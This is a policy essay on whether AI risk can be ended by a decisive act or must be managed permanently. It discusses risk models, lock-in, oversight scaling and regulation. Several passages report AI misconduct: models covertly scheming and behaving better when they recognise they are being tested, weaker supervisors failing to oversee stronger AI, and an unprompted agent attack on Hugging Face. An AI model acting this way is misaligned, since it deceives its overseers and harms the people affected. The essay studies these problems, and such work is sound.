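Private companies also have no special right to choose humanity's future. Constantin reports that OpenAI's leaders say society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. If they mean it, leaving that part of the plan blank is more respectful than filling it in. A detailed endgame from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily become the default that everyone else has to argue against.

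These are good reasons for not describing the final state of the world, but weaker reasons for not describing the conditions for the next irreversible step. A developer can admit that it doesn't know what society should look like in 2100 and still publish what would make it stop training, who could overrule it, and what evidence it would need before giving an AI powers that people could not take back. Keeping those conditions secret would do little to reassure rivals, who would have to guess and might assume the worst.

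Vagueness also lets a company cite the prospect of a decisive transition to justify staying ahead, and gradual progress to justify releasing its next model before anyone has settled how the transition would work. Its leaders may sincerely hold both views, since they face real uncertainty. But if a company says the next few years are decisive, it should be able to say which decisions it means. If it expects to manage the danger indefinitely, it should be able to say who will do that work if the company fails.

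OpenAI has at least accepted that developers need some of these answers, and its policy aims include international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". Such an agreement could commit companies to specific actions, such as halting training if people can no longer monitor what their models are doing, even if it left the endpoint open.

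## Whether a stable endpoint would hold

Companies can leave their endgames vague, but anyone who accepts a large risk now to end the danger is relying on a prediction that the yearly risk will fall close to zero after the decisive act, treaty or launch, and stay there. If it settles at a moderate level instead, most of the long-term benefit disappears.

### How much depends on the later risk

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because humanity's future could be so long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk undermines the case for astronomical value unless the risk later falls a long way, because saving humanity from this century's dangers achieves little if the next century's will probably destroy it.

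In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth f × v. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk started at 20 percent or 2 percent. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v / r, which is half a century when the risk is 2 percent and a twentieth of a century when it is 20 percent.

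The result changes if the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then drops to a lower level. The benefit becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

where V is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed the value of one century. Everything else comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period. With a risk of 20 percent per century during the danger, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth this many centuries of human life:

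| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(The paper's prose gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but its own formula and table give 16.) Thorstad compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

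Assuming that future centuries will be more valuable isn't enough by itself to make the argument work. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, and the risk stays at 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth less than five times the value of the present century. If the risk stayed at 0.2 percent, the same proportional cut would be worth about 50,000 times that value.

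Under the model, permanent management would not secure humanity's long-term future either. An inspectorate that permanently cut existential risk from 20 percent to 2 percent per century would add 45 centuries to humanity's expected future. That is a large gain by ordinary standards, but humanity would still have almost no chance of surviving for a million years. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and his argument does not challenge that case.

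### Reasons to expect a fall

For the bottom row of the table, the risk has to fall 2,000-fold within two centuries. Thorstad thinks writers have mostly asserted such a fall without defending it in detail. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little in either about why this would happen soon or how it would cut the risk by so much. He considers unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, so its reasons to reduce the risk would grow at most twentyfold.

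Settling other planets would help much less against a superintelligence than against asteroids and supervolcanoes, because a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably also overpower a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people will not build those for many millennia.

He considers the economic argument, in which richer societies buy more safety and the risk follows a Kuznets curve, among the best. But he objects that the 2020 version treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend directly on the level of technology, which largely meets that objection. They have not resolved his other doubt, that real countries would rather let others pay for safety than spend as the model's planner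 would. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since people who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

Thorstad calls the arguments for a fall in risk "inconclusive", a word he says he uses to let readers decide how weak they are. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That possibility is the central argument for people hoping for an exit from AI danger, so his paper leaves their case unproven but does not refute it.

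### Uncertainty and the guardian AI

Shulman replied that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity won't reach a robustly safe state. If the odds of reaching one are even, humanity's expected future is still enormous, about half as long as if safety were guaranteed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world follows the best case in the table and a 90 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the chance of the best case is only 1 percent, the same cut is worth 1.7 centuries.

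Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether anyone had properly answered Thorstad. A commenter there quoted Thorstad's response to arguments like Shulman's, which he calls "shedding zeros". Defenders of astronomical value tell him that their case can survive losing a few orders of magnitude to each objection, and he asks whether it can survive all the losses combined. An advantage of ten billion to one shrinks to ten to one after three objections that each reduce it by a factor of a thousand.

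Shulman's point shows that the future is worth protecting, but it doesn't show that a dangerous act is worth attempting. Such an act must raise the overall chance of lasting safety, even after counting the risk that it causes extinction. If slower methods offer a 50 percent chance of lasting safety, an act with a 20 percent risk of extinction must offer more than a 62.5 percent chance of lasting safety if humanity survives it.

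A reader of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* questioned his assumption of constant risk on other grounds. Worlds that survive for many centuries will mostly be ones where the risk was low all along. Suppose people think the risk per century is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. They should expect an average risk of about 10 percent in the next century. If they survive ten centuries, they should expect about 2 percent, because most of the dangerous worlds will have perished. The average has fallen fivefold even though no world has become safer. A low estimate after a long quiet period is therefore reasonable, but it is not evidence that a treaty or machine is working.

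The most direct reason to expect a real fall in risk is that a trustworthy AI could stop later threats. Another commenter under the same post argued that if the first superhuman AI doesn't destroy humanity, a later one would find it much harder, because it would face an opponent of similar ability with a head start. That is plausible if attackers have no great advantage over defenders. The defending AI would also have to remain trustworthy as its operators upgraded it to keep pace with newer systems. Each upgrade is a small transition with its own risk, so the danger ends only if the upgrades stop or become steadily safer.

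### AGI and lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in detail how an AI-run institution could last. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because the founders die, their successors want other things, and nobody can ask the founders what an ambiguous clause meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make each of these problems solvable.

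An institution could store a description of its goals on computers in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. If each of ten copies had an independent 1 percent chance of damage each year, and the institution repaired them annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 100 billion billion. A written description still needs interpreting, so the institution could also preserve whole minds, either AI systems or emulations of human brains. When a new kind of dispute arose, it could restart the original mind and ask how the goals applied.

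The institution would need faithful officials as much as faithful records. AI officials need not age or retire. The institution could test them, have copies watch one another, and restore an earlier version of any that began to drift. It could survive natural disasters by spreading its computers widely. It would also need enough power to defeat challengers. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

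They allow that an outside force might stop the institution, or that its own values might require it to change or shut down. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects even a power that dominated the Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which is too far off to matter for AI policy. A much more serious condition is that developers must already know how to make AI pursue the goals they intend. Error correction would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one, and it would not protect against a flaw that every copy shares.

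The argument is about what AGI would make feasible, not what people will choose to do. The standard is also very demanding. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the natural extinction risk used as the benchmark for an exit.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more cautious estimate in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. In Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he includes AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the possible causes. He isn't confident that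 any of them will occur.

### Preserving a bad settlement

The same mechanisms that would preserve a good settlement would also preserve a bad one, such as a lasting tyranny. The hazard rate is a poor guide to whether a settlement is good, because it counts only future catastrophes. A world locked into a terrible arrangement could have a yearly hazard of almost zero because it would already have lost most of what a catastrophe could destroy.

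This can happen even if the founders aren't tyrants. Thomas Cederborg gives an example in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*. Coherent extrapolated volition is a well-known proposal that a superintelligence should aim at roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A later version, which uses a kind of parliament to settle disagreements between people, turned out to give extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Cederborg thinks the result would be far worse than extinction, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years.

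The founders of a settlement face a trade-off between making it durable and leaving it open to correction. If later generations can easily amend it, they can fix its flaws, but they can also dismantle the protections that keep the risk low. The founders could make some rules much harder to change than others, but they would have to know which ones they had got right.

### Pressure from inside

MIRI hoped that a pivotal act would give humanity a long, stable period to find such flaws. Cederborg argues that even if an AI removed every outside competitor, humanity might not gain much time, because the people in charge of the AI could still have reasons to hurry.

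His main scenario makes generous assumptions. A group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them calm and sane, and removes all danger from rival projects. They can study for as long as they like before launching a "Sovereign AI", which would reorganise the world. A majority can approve the launch or take away a member's vote. As a precaution, the group has tried each new enhancement on only a quarter of its members.

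The newest generation then discovers that its enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may remove its votes, and it would permanently lose its say over the design of the Sovereign AI. It therefore has a strong reason to push for launching the AI immediately, based on a popular proposal in which nobody has yet found a serious problem. Its members are the most capable minds in existence and may be very persuasive. They might even argue, truthfully, that further enhancement is dangerous because it can change people's values.

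People who can build an AI that hits its target aren't necessarily good at judging whether the target is wise. Cederborg compares them to engineers who can put a person on the moon but may have no special ability to predict how the project will affect society.

He also describes a case without enhanced minds. Suppose ordinary voters control the limited AI, and a launch requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side starts with, say, 72 percent support and loses one point a year. After a little over five years it can no longer approve a launch alone, so it may launch before then despite its doubts.

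The earlier formula for a treaty that may collapse shows how strong this pressure can be. Set the background hazard to zero, because the AI has removed every outside threat. Let c be the yearly chance that the group loses control, L the share of the future's value that it believes it would then lose, and s the fraction by which further study cuts the risk of a hidden flaw each year. The group will launch when that risk has fallen to

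x = c × L / (c + s)

If c is 10 percent, L is one half and s is 10 percent, the group launches at a 25 percent risk of disaster. If it did not fear losing control, it would keep studying as long as study reduced the risk. Guaranteeing the losers of any vote a decent share of the future would reduce the pressure to launch early. If that guarantee halved what the group expected to lose, the group would wait until the risk was 12.5 percent.

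Cederborg accepts that the newest generation might confess and hope for the best, and that every added detail makes his scenario less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the belief that there will be plenty of time later to analyse what a superintelligence should aim at. The scenario works as a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often such pressure would arise. A group that planned for the pressure could agree in advance on a minimum period of study. However, the agreement would need an enforcer that no faction could capture, so somebody would still have to manage the danger after the outside threats had gone.

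### Whether alignment carries over to stronger models

Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. An exit through trustworthy AI becomes more likely if developers can settle on an alignment method for one generation of models and apply it unchanged to much stronger ones without failures becoming more common or more serious.

Research in 2025 made progress on individual models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against covert behaviour, and described the results that September in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across varied tests. But the models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not extend to ordinary use. The experiment also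 measured whether the training carried over to new situations, which is easier to achieve than having it carry over to a more capable model.

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied the gap in capability more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent. When the supervised system had that lead, the supervisor succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and less than 14 percent of the time in the three other games. The games are simple, and better methods may do better, but the results don't support the idea that oversight carries over automatically to more capable systems.

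Events in 2026, such as the unprompted attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also suggest that AI will need permanent management. So far developers have had to keep repairing alignment as models improve, as that view would predict.

### Whether defence gains on attack

A low hazard is much easier to maintain if better AI helps defenders more than attackers. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few of them.

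The skill at finding unknown flaws that made OpenAI's Astra a "Critical" risk also helps people repair those flaws. The number of flaws AI finds therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A better measure is how long systems remain exposed. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a newly discovered flaw and a hospital needs 60 days to install the repair. The hospital is exposed for 55 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times faster and the hospital's procedures stay the same, the hospital is exposed for 59.5 days, no matter how quickly someone wrote the repair.

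If exposure times fell for several generations of models, including at hospitals and small utilities, that would be good evidence for a stable endpoint. The evidence so far shows attackers and defenders both getting stronger, with no clear lasting advantage for defenders. Even if defenders gained a clear advantage in software, it might not extend to biology, where factories may need months to produce a vaccine that an AI designed in a day.

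### Whether limits survive a change of government

Recent American experience is discouraging. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In May 2025 his administration cancelled Biden's rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

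Both were executive measures, which a new president can undo far more easily than a treaty or a law. Neither was a limit on AI development that foreign inspectors could verify, so they are weak evidence about how such a limit would fare. By late 2026 the United States and China had discussed guardrails but had published no such limit, so this remains untested.

If a verified limit survived one change of government, that would be a modest reason for optimism. Suppose observers think the limit is equally likely to be fragile, with a 50 percent chance of surviving each change, or sturdy, with a 98 percent chance. After it survives one change, they should be 66 percent confident that it is sturdy. After three, they should be 88 percent confident. In the United States, three changes of president would normally take until at least January 2037.

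## Choosing a strategy when the length of the danger is unknown

Good evidence about whether a treaty or a trustworthy AI would keep working may not arrive until the late 2030s. Governments and companies have to choose a strategy before then, so they need to know what happens if they choose the wrong one.

### Two ways to be wrong

| | An exit is possible | No exit is possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan for an exit** | The danger falls close to zero after a period of high risk | People have taken a large risk for nothing, used up other countries' trust and left weak institutions to manage the danger |
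| **Plan for permanent management** | People spend years exposed to a danger they could have ended | The hazard stays low for as long as the institutions work |

A country that wrongly expects an exit might race ahead, break promises to its rivals and neglect its inspectors, because it thinks it will soon need neither rivals nor inspectors. If the danger continues, it has to ask those same rivals for help. Wrongly expecting permanent danger is a less dramatic mistake but can be as deadly, because it can lead a country to wait too long. If the risk of catastrophe while waiting is 0.2 percent a year, fifty unnecessary years add up to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Neither plan is a safe default, as Bostrom also argues about superintelligence.

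One reason to lean towards managing the danger while it is unclear how long it will last is that people who do so for too long can still change course if they survive, whereas a failed gamble on a one-time exit can't be undone. But the chance to change course may not last, because a technological lead can disappear and a treaty can collapse.

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, argues that continual risk management is not enough, because a constant hazard is eventually fatal, and that AI governance should aim for an endgame in which the risk stays negligible. But its example of what an endgame must achieve is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A steady hazard of 0.2 percent a year would meet the lower end of that standard, since the expected time to failure would be 500 years. A good inspectorate might also meet it while the danger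 continued.

### When a successful launch might not end the danger

The example below is this reference's own calculation, with invented inputs. Humanity faces a background hazard, m0, of 0.2 percent a year. It can launch a superintelligence now, at a one-off risk x, or never launch one. A successful launch has a probability p of ending the danger, in which case the hazard falls to m1, 0.002 percent a year. If the launch succeeds but doesn't end the danger, the hazard stays at 0.2 percent.

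Suppose the goal is the longest expected survival time. Without a launch, humanity can expect to last 1/0.002 = 500 years. After a successful launch, it can expect 1/0.00002 = 50,000 years if the danger has ended and 500 if it has not. Launching is therefore better when

(1 − x) × [p × 50,000 + (1 − p) × 500] > 500

If p is 0.5, the term in square brackets is 25,250 years. The launch is then worthwhile with only a 2 percent chance of success, so the highest acceptable risk is 98 percent.

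Now suppose the goal is the best chance of surviving the next century. Without a launch, that chance is e^(−0.2), or 81.9 percent. With the danger over, it is e^(−0.002), or 99.8 percent. Launching is better when

(1 − x) × [p × 0.998 + (1 − p) × 0.819] > 0.819

If p is 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.908, and the highest acceptable risk is 10 percent. The same steps give the other figures:

| Goal | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
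|---|---|---|---|
| Longest expected survival | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Best chance of surviving 1,000 years | 86% | 76% | 38% |
| Best chance of surviving 100 years | 18% | 10% | 2% |

For someone who wants the longest expected survival, doubts about the exit hardly matter. Even a one-in-ten chance of lasting 50,000 years adds 5,000 years to the average, ten times what humanity could expect without a launch. For someone who wants humanity to survive a single century, a launch can remove at most an 18 percent risk. Halving p roughly halves that benefit, so the acceptable risk falls almost in proportion. If p is 0.5, the first person can accept a 98 percent risk and the second a 10 percent risk. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* leads to a similarly high tolerance for risk as the first person's if the background hazard would otherwise never end.

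Expected survival can be an odd basis for such a decision. With p at 0.1 and a launch risk of 90 percent, launching raises expected survival from 500 years to 545. But launching has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone at once, a 9 percent chance of leaving the old danger in place, and only a 1 percent chance of leading to the long future that accounts for most of the average.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, so the high risks in the table apply only to people who must launch now or never. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, someone who wants the longest expected survival should wait until the risk has fallen to about 1.9 percent when p is 1 or 0.5, and to 1.8 percent when p is 0.1. If the risk starts at 20 percent, someone who wants to survive the century should wait until it has fallen to 1.9, 1 or 0.2 percent for the same three values of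 p. At p = 0.5, the two would therefore launch at risks of 1.9 and 1 percent if they could wait, compared with 98 and 10 percent if they couldn't.

### Testing a plan against both beliefs

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that policies based on contested forecasts tend to fail either because nobody can agree on the assumptions or because people agree on them too confidently and the future turns out differently. It recommends robust decision making, which tests each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the ones in which it fails.

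A simple test with two futures keeps the background hazard at 0.2 percent a year. It assumes that a launch today carries a 5 percent risk, that safety work cuts this risk by 10 percent a year, and that a permanent inspectorate would halve the background hazard. The table gives the chance of catastrophe within a century.

| Strategy | A successful launch ends the danger | It does not |
|---|---|---|
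| Launch now and build no inspectorate | 5.2% | 22% |
| Build the inspectorate and never launch | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Build the inspectorate, launch after 20 years, and keep it if the danger remains | 2.8% | 10.1% |

Launching now is better than never launching only if one is at least 75 percent confident that success would end the danger. If the inspectorate achieved nothing, 24 percent confidence would be enough. Managing the danger well therefore makes a gamble on ending it harder to justify, even for people who believe it can be ended.

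In both futures, the mixed strategy is better than launching now. It is also better than never launching if the chance that a launch would end the danger is above about 8 percent. But it needs a government that can wait twenty years without being overtaken, and an inspectorate that keeps operating after the launch, even though many people expected the launch to make the inspectorate unnecessary.

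Gan runs a broader test of this kind, comparing several rules for slowing AI development in ten versions of his model. In two of the versions, the danger continues after AI outperforms top experts. Setting minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across the ten versions. Pausing development and moving the freed computing power into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. A monthly risk ceiling can lower it by up to 74 points, but can also raise it by 24 points.

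A planner who doesn't know how long the danger will last should therefore prefer the first two rules, because they help in every version. Gan also finds that delay late in development is more worthwhile if the danger continues afterwards, because what researchers learn during the delay protects people for as long as it lasts. Someone who expects an exit has more reason to pause early.

### Measures that help either way

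Convergence Analysis thinks planners who don't clearly favour one strategy should prefer measures that serve several "theories of victory", its term for an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. The theories it discusses are an indefinite moratorium, a single controlled AI or agency that enforces safety, and defensive technology that keeps ahead of attacks. Better public understanding and more capable governance organisations would help with all three. A robust plan might also be conditional, with one strategy if alignment proves easy and another if it doesn't.

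In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort ways of increasing resilience into four groups. They call three of the groups "no regret" policies, because these would help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes a superintelligence. Examples include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government and developing defences against known risks. The fourth group, which includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one, would help with normal AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue these policies cautiously, while preparing to change course.

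Jackson argues in his paper for RAND that resilience can also be a hedge for a country that doesn't know who will win the AI race. However, measures that both camps support don't pass automatically, and few people may be willing to fight for a policy that is everyone's second choice. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that both camps favour transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US government had taken no concrete action on them.

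### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Small, reversible steps are especially useful before an irreversible one. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and scaling it up now would gain 100 units if it is good and lose 80 if it is bad, for an average gain of 10. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which it is but reduce the possible gain to 90. Scaling it up only if it proves good would then gain 45 on average, so waiting is better even though the average gain from acting now is positive.

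In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should handle such decisions. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale back down. People learn about the technology both as the firm expands it and as time passes. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator knows no more than the firm does, and is unsure how the firm learns and how much it likes risk.

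The best rule in the model is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date, and it adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result.

Their proof sets the cap at the path the regulator would follow if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the result the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes more slowly, it must have learned something discouraging or expect to learn something useful by waiting. Since the firm worries less about harm than society does, anything that makes the firm hesitate is also a good reason for society to hesitate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already found that the worst case can be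 arbitrarily bad without a robust rule of this kind.

Their second result is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would still have reason to follow later, whatever had happened in the meantime. A rule that works only if the regulator binds itself in advance is fragile when governments change every few years. The results also hold if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, provided that this gets no easier as the technology grows.

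A regulator can set such a cap without forecasting when the danger will end. The cap can rise until it no longer restrains anyone if the evidence is reassuring, or remain strict for generations if the evidence stays worrying. But the proof addresses only the regulator's ignorance about the firm. The regulator still has to set the cap based on its own beliefs about how harmful the technology might be, and those beliefs could be wrong.

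The model also has a single firm, perfect enforcement and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They write that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. A few months later, Amodei drew a more worrying lesson from the attack on Hugging Face.

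### Institutions that can close or continue

The agency that runs a speed limit must be able to shrink if the danger ends and carry on if it doesn't. It could begin by renting offices and borrowing experts, since many lasting assets pay for themselves only after a decade or more. If the evidence pointed to a long danger, it could then build its own laboratories and training programme. Records of chips and incidents are worth keeping from the start because they are hard to reconstruct later.

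Governments don't always give up powers they no longer need. In one case Kapoor and Narayanan describe, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. By contrast, terrorist attacks with dynamite contributed to a lasting growth in state surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency controls on AI would follow the second pattern, because another powerful technology will always come along to justify them. If an agency may need to close, courts or legislators should therefore have the power to close it.

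### Aiming for delay

Most companies, agencies and campaigners cannot end the danger, however long they expect it to last. One view is that they should try to postpone the next catastrophe, even by a few months or years, and leave a permanent solution to others. If there is an exit, a delay gives people more time to reach it. Otherwise, it still gives them more years of life. Delaying a catastrophe also takes less power than ending the danger, so it should alarm rivals less, which matters a lot if Critch is right about the effects of planning a pivotal act.

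But a series of delays can fail at any point. If an exit is twenty years away and each attempt to gain five years has an 80 percent chance of success, humanity has only a 41 percent chance of succeeding all four times. Yudkowsky also expects the number of actors who can build dangerous AI to keep growing, which might make each delay harder than the last. If he is right that nothing short of a decisive act would stop them, delay by more modest means may be impossible. Delay is a sensible aim for most actors, but somebody still has to work on what comes after it.

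### Where mixing fails

Two measures are easy to combine when neither undoes the other. A government can, for example, both hire more inspectors and buy more backup generators. Measures are much harder to combine when a single exception defeats one of them, as with secrecy. Suppose ten developers can build a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it within a year is then 65 percent. The other developers' caution doesn't help much after that, because anyone can copy the published model and nobody can recall it.

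The expected length of the danger affects whether secrecy or publication looks better. A secret with a 20 percent chance of leaking each year has an 80 percent chance of lasting one year, a 33 percent chance of lasting five and about a 1 percent chance of lasting twenty. Someone planning a single decisive project might reasonably rely on the secret, but someone who expects a century of danger should assume it will leak, and may prefer to publish early so that defenders can study the technology. Publishing half the secret could give attackers enough to work with while leaving defenders without what they need.

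Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two worldviews is unlikely to work, because protection against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI, while protection against ordinary misuse calls for spreading AI and power widely. Their own plan is to promote open models while staying ready to change course, but a government that changed its mind could restrict only future models, not those already released. They would answer that central control is also hard to undo and creates single points of failure.

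If few measures serve several endgames, Convergence Analysis suggests that planners might "go all in" on one endgame or a small group of compatible ones. That may be sensible for a single organisation with a limited budget, but groups in the same society that commit to different endgames can undermine one another's plans. A moratorium can hold back AI that other people need for defence, and it can fail if one developer publishes a dangerous model.

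Sometimes people can follow one strategy for a while and then switch to another. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a few months to prepare, after which the models could become widely available. This would satisfy many people who fear a wave of cyberattacks after each release. It would not address the fear of a superintelligence, because people with that fear see the release itself as the irreversible step.
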